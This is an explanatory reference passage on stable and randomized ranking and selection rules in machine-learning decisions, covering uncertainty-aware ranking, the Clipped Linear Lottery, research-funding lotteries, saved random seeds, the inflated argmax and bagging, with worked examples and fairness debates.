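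*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* reports a much smaller loss for films. The researchers estimated each film's average rating from a tenth of the available ratings, then ranked 40 films from one genre. Ranking by randomly drawn merits instead of average merits lowered the value of the list by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under other settings. Devic and colleagues cite this result as nearly 99% of the optimum.

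The two results use different scales, though. The film study divided each total by the best possible total, without subtracting the worst. Suppose two films have average ratings of 4 and 3 stars. With weights of 1 and 0.63 for first and second place, the right order is worth 5.89 and the wrong order 5.52, so the wrong order scores 94% and a coin toss scores 97% on average. A 1% loss on this scale can therefore be a large part of the gain from sorting. The film researchers note that the industry considers a 2% drop quite substantial.

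A trial at the KDD 2020 conference tested whether the lottery made recommendations less useful to real users. Of the 461 people who used the paper recommender, 213 got sorted lists and 248 got lists from the lottery. The lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the group that users saw least. Both sets of users looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations on average. Those with sorted lists read more abstracts (3.7 against 2.7) and those with lottery lists saved more bookmarks (0.61 against 0.32), but none of the differences was statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss of quality.

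### When is the cost large?

Suppose A and B compete for one place, and A's probability of being qualified is higher by d. Uncertainty-aware ranking picks B with probability (1 − d)/2, and each such pick lowers the expected number of qualified hires by d, so the expected loss is d(1 − d)/2. The loss is greatest at d = 0.5, where it is 0.125 of a qualified hire. It is only 0.045 at d = 0.1, where the candidates are nearly tied, and at d = 0.9, where the model is nearly certain and the rule rarely picks B.

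With more than two labels, the rule can do worse than a random order, as Devic and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an employer values an irrelevant candidate at 0, a suitable one at 9 and an extremely relevant one at 10. A is certainly suitable. B has a 0.6 probability of being extremely relevant and is otherwise irrelevant, so B's expected value is 6. The rule uses only the order of the labels and puts B first 60% of the time, so the candidate ranked first has an average value of 7.2, compared with 7.5 under a random order.

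The losses can be much larger in a long list. In an example from *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, a job site knows that one applicant has a merit of 1 and that exactly one of 20 applicants from a less familiar group has a slightly higher merit, but not which one. Recommending the known applicant yields a merit of 1. The original lottery, which allows for merits that are linked in this way, must give each of the 20 an equal chance, and it yields little more than 1/20 on average. The researchers count this as an advantage, because the site could recover the whole loss by finding out more about the unfamiliar group. That is a good argument if an employer can get better information at a reasonable price before having to decide.

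### Mixing the lottery with sorting

An employer who finds that the full lottery lowers the quality of decisions too much can use it only some of the time. Devic and colleagues analyse a mixture that applies uncertainty-aware ranking with probability φ and sorts otherwise. Its value is the average of the two methods' values, weighted by φ and 1 − φ. With φ = 0.5, the score on the census data would be about 0.86.

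The mixture is (φ, 1 − φ)-approximately stable. When the predictions change from P to P′, the lottery's contribution to any rank probability changes by at most φ · ‖P − P′‖₁, because the lottery is 1-stable. The sharper constant for the lottery reduces this bound to (φ/2) · ‖P − P′‖₁. Sorting's contribution can change by its full weight, 1 − φ. With φ = 0.5, an arbitrarily small change in the predictions can still raise or lower a nearly tied candidate's chance of first place by 0.5. Each reduction of 0.1 in this jump lowers the score by about 0.027 on the census data and 0.014 on the student data.

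*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* shows that a ranking can be partly fair while losing less value than a mixture does. A ranking is φ-fair if each candidate's chance of a place in the top k is at least φ times her probability of being among the k best. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such limits, can search for the most valuable φ-fair ranking. Suppose one candidate is certainly qualified, two others are each qualified with probability 1/2, and only the top two places matter. The program reaches φ = 6/7 without losing any value, while the mixture loses a little value at every φ above 0.

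But the linear program is no more stable than the mixture. For two nearly tied candidates, it gives the one slightly ahead a 1 − φ/2 chance of first place and the other a φ/2 chance. When their order reverses, each chance changes by 1 − φ, the same amount as in the mixture.

### Choosing k candidates

Many decisions only require a list of winners. Goldberg and colleagues study this case in their 2026 paper on smooth lotteries. Each of n candidates receives r reviews with scores between 0 and 1, and a funder picks k of them. If X is the table of reviews and p(X) the list of selection probabilities, a rule is L-smooth if

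‖p(X) − p(X′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖X − X′‖₁ for all review tables X and X′.

This condition, unlike γ-stability, limits the total change in selection probabilities over all candidates, but it also implies a limit for each candidate. The probabilities always add up to k, so total gains equal total losses, and no candidate's probability can change by more than half the total change. If one review changes by δ, each candidate's probability of selection therefore changes by at most Lδ/2.

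Their proposal, the Clipped Linear Lottery, starts from each candidate's average review and has three steps:

1. Scale: multiply every average by a slope w.
2. Shift: add the same number b to all the results.
3. Clip: replace anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.

The rule sets b so that the final probabilities add up to k. Such a b always exists, because raising b increases the total continuously from 0 to n. The paper's example has four candidates for two places, with w = 2 and b = −0.6.

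| Candidate | Average review | After scaling | After shifting | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 or lower | 0.6 or lower | 0 or lower | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 or higher | 1.6 or higher | 1 or higher | 1 |

The funder can carry out the draw with one random number. She lays the chances end to end on a line of length 2, picks a random point between 0 and 1, and selects the candidates whose segments contain that point and the point 1 further along. Here candidate 4 always wins, and the other winner is candidate 2 if the random number is below 0.2 and candidate 3 otherwise.

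*Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (2020) had already studied shifting and clipping for individual fairness. It proved that this method gives the highest expected total score among rules under which two candidates' chances of selection differ by no more than their scores do.

### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Suppose that a reviewer's change of mind raises candidate 2's average from 0.40 to 0.45. Scaling doubles the difference, so her chance would go from 0.2 to 0.3. But the chances would then add up to 2.1, and there are only two places. The rule has to lower b by 0.05, which takes 0.05 from candidate 2 and 0.05 from candidate 3 and leaves them at 0.25 and 0.75. (This assumes that candidates 1 and 4 are well clear of the cut-offs.)

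In a large lottery, the correction is spread over many people. The candidate keeps nearly all of her 0.10 and her rivals together lose nearly 0.10, so the total change approaches 0.20, twice the change in her scaled average. The rule therefore sets w to Lr/2 instead of Lr to guarantee L-smoothness. Goldberg and colleagues searched for bad cases with 1,000 candidates and found one that reached 99% of the limit, so the factor of 2 isn't an artefact of the proof.

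### How much value must a smooth rule give up?

Regret is the value that a rule gives up compared with always choosing the k highest-scoring candidates. Goldberg and colleagues prove two bounds on the worst case, in units of the average review:

- The regret of the Clipped Linear Lottery is at most k(1 − k/n) / (2Lr).
- The worst-case regret of any L-smooth rule is at least k(1 − k/n)² / (2Lr), provided that L is at least (1 − k/n)/r.

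With 100 candidates, 10 places, four reviews per candidate and L = 1, the lottery's regret is at most 1.125, compared with a worst case of 9 for choosing at random. No 1-smooth rule can guarantee a regret below about 1.01. This lower bound is the lottery's bound multiplied by 1 − k/n, here 0.9, so another 1-smooth rule could improve on the lottery's guarantee by at most 10%. Doubling the number of reviews would halve both bounds.

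The proof of the upper bound uses geometry. Among all lists of probabilities that add up to k, the lottery picks the one closest to the scaled scores. At a closest point, moving towards any other permitted list can't reduce the distance at first. Applying this to the list that gives the top k candidates probability 1 shows that

w · regret ≤ (sum of the top k candidates' probabilities) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities).

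The right side is at most k(1 − k/n)/4, and dividing by w = Lr/2 gives the bound. The bound is exact, for example, when ten candidates have averages 0.25 above the other ninety. The lottery then gives each of those ten a 0.55 chance and each of the others a 0.05 chance, so on average it misses 4.5 of the best ten and loses 0.25 for each miss.

The lower bound comes from an instance that no smooth rule can handle well. All 100 candidates start with a score of zero from every reviewer. The rule must still choose ten, and the selection probabilities of the ten least likely candidates sum to at most 1. If all reviews of these ten rise by δ, the reviews change by 40δ in total. The selection probabilities then change by at most 40δ in total, and at most half of that can be an increase for these ten. The rule therefore selects at most 1 + 20δ of them on average, although they are now the best ten,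 so the regret is at least δ(9 − 20δ). This bound is largest at δ = 0.225, where it is about 1.01.

Goldberg and colleagues call values of L of 1/r and above especially natural, because changing one review changes the average by 1/r times as much. But L = 1/r makes w equal to 1/2, and the lottery is then very flat. A candidate with perfect reviews would have a chance at most 0.5 higher than one with the worst possible reviews. If a conference gave talks to 10% of its papers, a paper two points above average on a scale of 1 to 10 would have only about a 21% chance. With three reviews per candidate, L would have to be 3 for a two-point gap to raise a candidate's chance from 0 to 1. A one-point change by a single reviewer could then alter a candidate's chance by up to 0.17.

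### Other smooth rules

Uncertainty-aware ranking can also fill k places. The following comparison is original to this reference. Suppose there are two labels and each candidate's score is her probability of being qualified. If that probability changes by x, the label drawn for her changes with probability x. When it does, at most one person gains a place and one loses a place, so the selection probabilities change by at most 2x in total. The rule is therefore 2-smooth in the scores, as is a Clipped Linear Lottery with w = 1. The table compares the two rules when there are ten places, ten candidates are certainly qualified and ninety each have a 0.5 probability of being qualified.

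| Rule | Chance for each of the ten | Chance for each of the ninety | Expected qualified hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery | 0.55 | 0.05 | 7.75 |
| Uncertainty-aware ranking | 0.18 | 0.09 | 5.9 |
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5.5 |

At the same smoothness, uncertainty-aware ranking does little better than chance here. About 55 people draw the label "qualified" and tie for ten places, so the ten who are certain to be qualified have no advantage over the others with that label. The gap between the two rules nearly disappears when qualified people are scarce. If the ten each have a 0.5 probability of being qualified and the other ninety have none, the expected number of qualified people selected is 2.64 for uncertainty-aware ranking and 2.75 for the Clipped Linear Lottery. An employer with many good applicants for few places should therefore use finer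 labels or a different rule.

Top-k softmax fills the places by Plackett–Luce sampling at a chosen temperature. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this method can also reach any level of smoothness, but its regret bound has an extra factor of log n. For 100 candidates, ten places, four reviews and L = 1, the bound is 8.5, only slightly below the regret of 9 from choosing at random. The true regret is probably much lower. A rough calculation for ten candidates equally far ahead of ninety others gives a regret of at most 2.3, about twice that of the Clipped Linear Lottery.

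Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Approximation* that when softmax fills a single place, its Lipschitz constant must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options to keep the average loss within δ. They also constructed a piecewise linear rule that never picks an option more than δ below the best and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 4/δ for any number of options. Softmax doesn't have this guarantee because it gives every option some chance of being picked.

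### The lotteries that funders use

Research funders already draw lots, mostly to save panels from arguing over proposals of similar quality. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began in 2013, and others followed, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation. Funders usually accept the best proposals, reject the weakest and give those in the middle equal chances.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a more elaborate version. It estimates each proposal's quality and an interval of plausible values, then sets a funding line at the k-th highest estimate. It funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those entirely below it and chooses among the rest by a lottery with equal odds. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called MERIT, which treats any ranking consistent with the intervals as possible. MERIT chooses the funding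 probabilities that maximise the expected number of true top-k proposals funded under the worst of these rankings.

Using these lotteries can make decisions only slightly worse. Goldberg and colleagues simulated a panel with 350 proposals and a conference with 1,000 papers, where some reviewers were stricter than others. Both interval-based lotteries selected about as many of the truly best third as sorting by estimates that corrected for strictness. Sorting by raw averages selected far fewer, so correcting for strictness mattered more than whether the funder drew lots. The lotteries may do this well partly because they leave little to chance. On the Swiss foundation's real data from 2020, each one funded about 28% of proposals outright and put fewer than 4% into the draw.

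Drawing lots for the middle tier doesn't make a rule stable, because a proposal can still jump from one tier to another. In one constructed case with ten proposals and three grants, a tiny drop in one estimate changes the Swiss rule from funding the top three for certain to giving all ten a 0.3 chance. Adding a grant can also lower a proposal's chance. On the 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524, because the lower funding line brought more proposals into the draw. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, an extra grant never lowers any proposal's chance.

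Goldberg and colleagues tested how much a single review can change the outcome. They simulated the choice of papers for talks at two machine-learning conferences, using 3,710 papers accepted by ICLR 2025 and 4,034 accepted by NeurIPS 2024. They also used 353 Swiss grant proposals. The papers had at least three reviews each on a scale of 1 to 10, and the proposals had at least five on a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers built each interval by leaving out one reviewer at a time and taking the range of the resulting averages. They tried every one-point change to a single review and kept the one that changed the selection probabilities most in total. The ratio in the table is that total divided by the size of the change on a scale of 0 to 1, so it can be compared with L.

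| Data | Share selected | MERIT: largest change for one candidate | MERIT: ratio | Swiss rule: largest change for one candidate | Swiss rule: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10% | 0.314 | 5.7 | 0.532 | 9.6 |
| ICLR | 33% | 0.001 | 5.4 | 0.634 | 11.4 |
| ICLR | 50% | 0.504 | 11.4 | 0.565 | 10.2 |
| NeurIPS | 10% | 0.321 | 5.8 | 0.633 | 11.4 |
| NeurIPS | 33% | 0.846 | 187.1 | 0.585 | 10.5 |
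| NeurIPS | 50% | 0.536 | 1,852.9 | 0.572 | 10.3 |
| Swiss grants | 10% | 0.471 | 4.7 | 0.923 | 18.7 |
| Swiss grants | 33% | 0.571 | 10.0 | 0.524 | 5.2 |
| Swiss grants | 50% | 0.564 | 7.0 | 0.429 | 21.4 |

In all but one of these cases, changing one reviewer's score by one point changed some paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3. The exception was MERIT on ICLR at 33%, where no paper's chance changed by more than about 0.001. The total still matters there because these small changes affected hundreds of papers. In the most extreme case, MERIT on NeurIPS at 50%, the ratio of 1,852.9 means that the selection probabilities changed by about 206 in total, so one point on one review shifted the equivalent of about 103 talks from some papers to others.

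These are the worst of many thousands of changes the researchers tried, so they don't show what a typical change would do. Worst-case guarantees don't show that either. The comparison also favours the existing rules, because the researchers used the worst jump they had observed for MERIT and the Swiss rule, but the theoretical limit for their own Clipped Linear Lottery. Even so, their lottery was much smoother at equal regret. It also had lower regret than softmax at every level of smoothness on all three data sets, though the gap was smaller when the share selected was 33% or 50%.

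These tests measure regret relative to the average review score. This measure suits the Clipped Linear Lottery, which treats the average as the measure of quality, better than MERIT, which is meant for funders who don't trust the numerical scale. The paper also states that smoothness causes more regret when scores are bunched together, but in its test with artificial scores, regret fell as the scores became more concentrated. The test result is easier to explain, since picking the wrong candidate adds little regret when all the scores are close.

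### When one candidate is clearly better

A funder may accept a lottery among similar proposals but refuse to let a clearly better one lose to a worse one. Goldberg and colleagues call this requirement ex post validity. It allows the funder to select a proposal only if the funder also selects every proposal whose interval lies entirely above that proposal's interval. A simple lottery among all proposals above a quality threshold can violate this requirement, because a very strong proposal may lose the draw to one that barely qualified.

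The demand can conflict with smoothness. Suppose all the intervals are very narrow and none overlap. The funder must then choose exactly the top k. If a tiny change in a review swaps the proposals in places k and k + 1, one proposal goes from certain funding to certain rejection, which no smooth rule allows.

Goldberg and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to widen the intervals until each extends at least 1/(2w) on either side of the proposal's score. One proposal then counts as clearly better only if its score is more than 1/w higher. Since chances rise from 0 to 1 over a score range of 1/w, either the better proposal is certain to win or the worse one is certain to lose. With w = 2, two proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 would have to be more than 4.5 points apart, and few funders would call only that "clearly better". The second solution keeps the original intervals but gives up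 the guarantee of smoothness. The funder adjusts the probabilities as little as possible so that it can draw only from valid sets of winners.

The choice should depend on how often a second panel would move a proposal's score outside its interval. If this would happen often, the interval is too narrow to show that one proposal is clearly better, and the funder should widen it. If it would hardly ever happen, the jumps that smoothness rules out will also be rare, and the funder loses little by insisting that the better proposal wins.

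## Can outcomes be stable without a lottery?

A γ-stable lottery keeps a candidate's chances steady, but not her result. In the earlier example, uncertainty-aware ranking gave A a 0.55 chance of first place before retraining. If the employer runs the lottery twice on those same predictions, the two draws put different candidates first with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, whereas sorting the predictions twice gives the same order. The main objection to getting stability from randomness is that A cares about whether she gets an interview, and a second draw could easily reverse that result even though her chances haven't changed.

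### Keeping the random numbers

The employer can answer much of this objection by saving the random numbers and reusing them, as in the earlier discussion of coupling. The lottery then gives the same order every time it is run on the same predictions, just as sorting does.

Retraining can still change the order, but not often. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 decides the order, and A comes first if that number is below her chance of first place. If retraining lowers her chance from 0.55 to 0.475, the order changes only if the number lies between those two values. The probability of that is 0.075, compared with about 0.50 if a new number were drawn after retraining.

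Alternatively, each candidate can keep her own number, with one more number for breaking ties. By the earlier calculation, the chance that a label changes is just under 0.15. The order changes with probability only 0.075, because changing one label only creates or breaks a tie, and half the time the saved tie-break gives the same order as before. Separate numbers can still be less stable than a single one. If both candidates' probabilities had fallen by 0.10, A's chance of first place would have stayed at 0.55, but separate numbers would have changed the order 9% of the time, while a single number would never have changed it.

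A single number is hard to use for a long list, because 30 candidates have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, and the employer must decide how numbers turn into orders before seeing the next model's predictions. Computer scientists call this problem correlated sampling. One solution is like throwing darts at a bar chart with a bar for each outcome. The employer saves a sequence of random darts and chooses the outcome whose bar is hit first. If the old and new distributions are a total variation distance δ apart, their charts share an area of 1 − δ and together cover 1 + δ. The outcome can change only if the first dart to hit either chart misses the shared area, which happens with probability 2δ/(1 + δ). *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method can guarantee a lower probability for all distributions. But with 10³² bars, almost every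 dart would miss, and *Stability is Stable* (2023) shows that no efficient method works in general under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Saving a separate number for each person is therefore the practical choice, and it can give steadier results than sorting. In Devic and colleagues' census experiment, half the L1 distance between the two networks' predictions averaged 0.486. With saved numbers, the order of the 30 people would therefore have changed in at most 49% of comparisons on average, while the sorted order changed in 95%. This calculation works only with two labels. With three labels and one number per person, the probability that a label changes can exceed the total variation distance. For the student whose row moved from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), that distance is 0.2, but her label changes 30% of the time.

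Learning theorists also reuse random numbers to keep outcomes stable. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) defines an algorithm as ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples, with the same internal random numbers, give the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) uses a separate saved random string for every possible input, similar to saving one random number for each candidate.

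Once the random numbers are saved, the rule is deterministic, so labels must still jump at some point. If A's number is 0.57, even a tiny change in her predicted probability changes her label if it crosses 0.57. Drawing the number at random only makes it unlikely that it falls between her old and new predictions. The number is also as arbitrary as a training seed, and if it is unlucky, A keeps it through every retraining. Each vacancy should have its own numbers, because a software supplier that reused A's number for every employer could cause all of them to reject her.

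### Who chooses the numbers?

Someone has to store the numbers, and candidates have to trust that nobody chose the numbers to favour a friend. New York City uses such numbers in school admissions. According to New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions*, every applicant receives a random number when she starts an application. If a school has too few seats, the number decides the order of applicants within each priority group, such as siblings of current students.

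More than 120,000 students take part each year. Since 2022, the city has shown them their numbers before applications are due. This makes the process more open and lets a family with a bad number list less popular schools. Naghizadeh and Wang (2026) used a game-theoretic model to study the effect in *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*. Earlier theory had found that revealing the numbers always helps more students get a place, but it assumed all students prefer the same schools. When preferences differ, revealing the numbers can help or hurt.

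An employer who chooses the seed in private could try many seeds until a favourite wins. The technology blog Educated Guesswork recommends publishing the list of names in a fixed order, the algorithm, and a method for computing the seed. Anyone should be able to verify the seed, but nobody should be able to predict it and no likely cheat should control it. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, meets these conditions by using lottery results or the last digits of stock prices to choose volunteers for a committee. The seed can also come from a public randomness beacon, which broadcasts new random numbers at regular intervals. Science News' *There’s no cheating this random number generator* describes a beacon that spreads the work across several institutions, so that users don't have to trust any single one.

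Reusing known numbers also makes it easier to retrain the model until a favourite wins, so the employer should record the predictions before the first draw and log every later training run.

### Returning more than one answer

A rule can also avoid randomness by giving a less definite answer. If two candidates are nearly tied, it returns both. The inflated argmax, which Soloff and colleagues designed for choosing the single best option, takes a list of scores w and a tolerance ε. It returns option j if moving the scores by less than ε, in Euclidean distance, could put j ahead of every other option by at least ε/√2:

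argmax^ε(w) = {j : dist(w, Rⱼ) < ε}, where Rⱼ = {v : vⱼ ≥ vₗ + ε/√2 for every other option l}.

The rule returns a single option exactly when the leader is ahead by at least ε/√2. It guarantees that any two lists of scores less than ε apart give answers with at least one option in common. With two options, this holds because the answer can change from {A} to {B} only if A's lead of at least ε/√2 becomes a lead of at least ε/√2 for B. The difference between the scores then changes by at least √2·ε, which requires the scores to move by a Euclidean distance of at least ε.

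In the running example, retraining moves the probabilities of being qualified from (0.60, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.55), a distance of about 0.112. With ε = 0.12, the required lead is about 0.085. A leads by 0.10 before retraining, so the rule returns only her. Afterwards B leads by 0.05, which is less than the required lead, so the rule returns both candidates.

A simpler rule with the same guarantee returns every option within ε/√2 of the leader. The inflated argmax can return fewer options when three or more are close. If two tie for the lead and a third is 0.6ε behind, the simpler rule returns all three, but the inflated argmax returns only the first two.

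Soloff and colleagues tested their method, the inflated argmax, on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They averaged the predictions of 200 networks, each trained on a random half of the 60,000 training pictures, and compared the results with those from 500 versions of the data that each left out one picture. With ε = 0.05, the method returned 1.018 labels per picture on average. Even for the least stable test picture, the labels returned with and without the omitted picture failed to overlap in only about 14% of the comparisons. The method returned the correct label alone for 88.6% of pictures, while choosing the most likely label from the same averaged predictions was correct for 89.3%.

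Liang and colleagues extended the inflated argmax to top-k selection and full rankings. Their inflated top-k keeps the k − 1 highest-scoring items and applies the inflated argmax to the rest, so it returns at least k items. If two lists of scores are less than ε apart, the sets it returns share at least k items. Their inflated full ranking returns a set of possible rankings. It builds each ranking from the top, and the next item can be any that the inflated argmax returns from those remaining. If two lists of scores are less than ε apart, their sets have at least one ranking in common.

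They tested the inflated top-k on Netflix ratings of 17,770 films. In each of 100 trials, they drew 1,000 customers, listed the 20 films with the highest average ratings, and then removed each customer in turn. They tested the full ranking on simulated data, ordering five variables by estimated importance and removing one data point at a time. In the table, a removal counts as a failure if the old and new answers have fewer than 20 films in common or, in the ranking test, no ranking in common.

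| Method | Average failure rate | Failure rate in the worst trial | Average size of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top 20 | 12.1% | 85.3% | 20 films |
| Inflated top 20 | 0.9% | 3.8% | 21.22 films |
| Ordinary ranking | 17.6% | 78% | 1 ranking |
| Inflated ranking | 1.6% | 12% | 1.76 rankings |

Part of this improvement comes from longer lists passing the test more easily. Another measure, the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either, rose only from 0.988 to 0.991. Films at the edge of the list still entered and left, although the old and new lists nearly always had 20 films in common. Sets of rankings can also become too large to read. For example, ten separate pairs of nearly tied items can give 1,024 rankings.

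The guarantee covers two answers at a time. Three retrainings could return {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} even if all the scores were within ε of each other, and no candidate would be in all three answers.

These methods also leave the hardest decision to the user. An employer with 20 interview places and 21 names still has to drop someone. If the employer tosses a coin whenever the rule returns both A and B, A's chance of an interview falls from 1 to 1/2 as soon as her lead drops below ε/√2. Goldberg and colleagues' Clipped Linear Lottery avoids this kind of jump. If the employer can hold one extra interview, no draw is necessary. Returning several answers therefore works well for shortlists and search results, but not for choosing who gets the only available kidney.

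### Steadier predictions

An engineer can keep the decision rule and reduce the noise in the predictions by averaging many models. In bagging (bootstrap aggregating), she trains each model on a random sample of the training data and averages their predictions. In *Stability via resampling*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) prove that bagging limits how much the output changes on average when one training example is removed at random. Their result holds for any data and applies to predictions that are lists of probabilities as well as single numbers.

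Williams and Schuler calculated how many models an engineer needs for seed stability, which requires that two seeds rarely give predictions ε or more apart. For n candidates, the probability that any prediction differs by that much is at most δ if the number of models, V, satisfies

V ≥ (ln(2n/δ) / ε²) · (4v² + 2ε/3),

where v² is the variance of one model's prediction for the candidate whose predictions vary most. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the engineer can always find a safe number without measuring v. The table applies the formula with δ = 0.1.

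| Candidates | ε | Standard deviation of one model's prediction | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 320 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 683 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,067 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 64,396 |

Williams and Schuler tested the first case with a small neural network and 100 simulated records. Without bagging, 75% of pairs of seeds gave predictions more than 0.1 apart for the same person. With bagging over 320 models, no pair among 1,000 seeds differed by that much.

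Bagging reduces how much the predictions fed into the decision rule change. Averaging 100 models cuts the typical change from a new seed to about a tenth of that for a single model. Under a γ-stable rule, the limit on how far anyone's chances can move falls by the same factor.

Even after averaging, a small change in scores can reverse the order of two candidates. Suppose that an average over infinitely many models would put A at 0.550 and B at 0.525, and that with a finite number of models the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two separately trained averages then disagree about the order only about 1% of the time. If the gap were 0.001 instead of 0.025, they would disagree almost half the time. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of models, so separating candidates whose scores are ten times closer takes 100 times as many models.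 Adding models never resolves an exact tie. But bagging reduces the number of people whose result depends on the seed, and an employer with few applicants near the cut-off may not need anything more.

The engineer could also average the rankings instead of the predictions. The average is a rank-probability matrix, which gives how often each candidate lands in each position, so drawing a ranking from it is again a lottery. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes a similar method for choosing k people. The method trains several models on different samples and gives a place to anyone whom every model puts in the top k. A draw weighted by the share of models that chose each person fills the remaining places.

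They tried this with 11 models on data about unemployed people in Switzerland, with places in a support programme for a quarter of them. With one type of model, the draw decided 32% of the places. The share of places that went to people who would stay unemployed for at least a year fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason why fairness requires that a person get a good. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. A draw gives the loser a real chance of getting the kidney in place of the kidney itself. Broome then argues that if equal claims require equal chances, it is implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves no chance. He therefore favours a lottery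 in which stronger claims have better odds. His argument is close to the case for γ-stability, which also rejects rules that let a tiny difference between two people fully determine the outcome.

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when some claims are much stronger than others. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 1% chance, few people would want the second ever to win. Jain and colleagues accept this point and suggest giving some of the places to the strongest candidates and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. This answers Hooker's case, but it brings back a sharp line between people who are certain of a place and those in the draw.

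They also argue that independent lotteries make it less likely that one model's mistake will shut the same person out of many organisations. This could happen in hiring, since more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same supplier of hiring software. In one of their simulations, when there were more than two organisations, a partial lottery that lowered the expected quality of selections by 2% reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

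They don't extend the argument to criminal trials. A court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty, not divide a limited number of acquittals among them, so drawing lots there would be unjust.

Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most researchers with doctorates favoured some random selection in awarding research grants. Supporters hope that it will help unconventional proposals and limit the advantage of past grant winners.

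Lotteries are more controversial in schools. In October 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to review one that Montgomery County, Maryland, uses for middle-school programmes. The county decides who can enter the draw by adjusting pupils' results for local conditions, such as family income. Nelson's *Don't Fail Kids at the Starting Line* (2026) defends the lottery as one of the few remaining ways to widen access to education, and notes that more Black and Latino pupils have enrolled since it began. The parents challenging it argue that it is unfair in practice to high-achieving Asian American pupils and violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, as the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reports in *抽籤背後的「色盲」迷思* (2026).

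Much of this dispute is about who may enter the draw, and that would remain contested if the county ranked pupils by their adjusted results instead. But the parents' complaint also applies to any draw with equal odds, because such a draw ignores every difference among the pupils who qualify. A weighted lottery would address part of this complaint by giving pupils with better results better odds, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks the best results should guarantee a place.

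Unpopularity alone is weak evidence against a lottery. Boehm (2026), in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery*, reports that San Francisco parents dislike the city's school lottery but expect to dislike its replacement even more. Some of the anger at a lottery may be about the shortage of good places, which no selection rule can remove.

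## What else is called stability in machine learning?

Researchers use "stability" for many properties besides γ-stability. These properties are easiest to compare by the step of the decision process they concern. Training data determine a model, the model turns an applicant's file into a prediction, and a decision rule turns everyone's predictions into an outcome. Most notions of stability limit how much a change in the input to one of these steps can affect its output.

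*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if every step in a sequence satisfies a Lipschitz condition, so does the whole sequence, and its constant is at most the product of the steps' constants. Suppose an edit to an applicant's file changes her predictions by at most 3 times the size of the edit. Uncertainty-aware ranking changes anyone's chance of any position by at most half the change in the predictions, so the edit can change those chances by at most 1.5 times its size. If the employer sorts the applicants instead, that step has no finite constant, and neither does the whole sequence unless the predictions never change. The product often overestimates how much the result can change, because one step may most magnify a change that the next step barely responds to.

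### From training data to model

In learning theory, a training method is stable if replacing a few training examples hardly changes the model it produces. The strictest common version, uniform stability with constant β, requires that replacing any one training example change the model's loss on any case by at most β. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is.

A very simple model predicts the same probability for every applicant, the share of 1,000 past hires who turned out to be qualified. Replacing one record changes that share by at most 0.001, so β is 0.001 if the loss is the absolute error. Another model copies the outcome of the most similar past hire. Replacing that hire's record can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so β is 1.

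Theorists care about this property because it limits overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new cases. Suppose we train one model on a set of people, and a second on the same set with one person replaced by someone new from the same population. The new person is a new case for the first model and a training example for the second, but the two models' losses on her differ by at most β. On average, then, the loss on new people exceeds the loss on training examples by at most β.

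Uniform stability guarantees much less for an individual applicant. It limits the change in the loss rather than in the prediction, and a change of only 0.001 in a prediction can reverse the order of two nearly tied candidates. For training methods that use random numbers, the usual definition averages the loss over the seed, so a method can be uniformly stable even if two seeds give very different predictions for the same person. Seed stability covers that case separately. It is defined as a probability rather than a ratio because the numerical distance between two seeds has no meaning.

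Differential privacy is a stronger condition, designed to protect the people in a data set. A procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so someone who sees the outcome learns very little about any single record. The change also shifts any outcome's probability by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or about 0.05. A training method this private is therefore uniformly stable, with β of about 0.05 if losses lie between 0 and 1.

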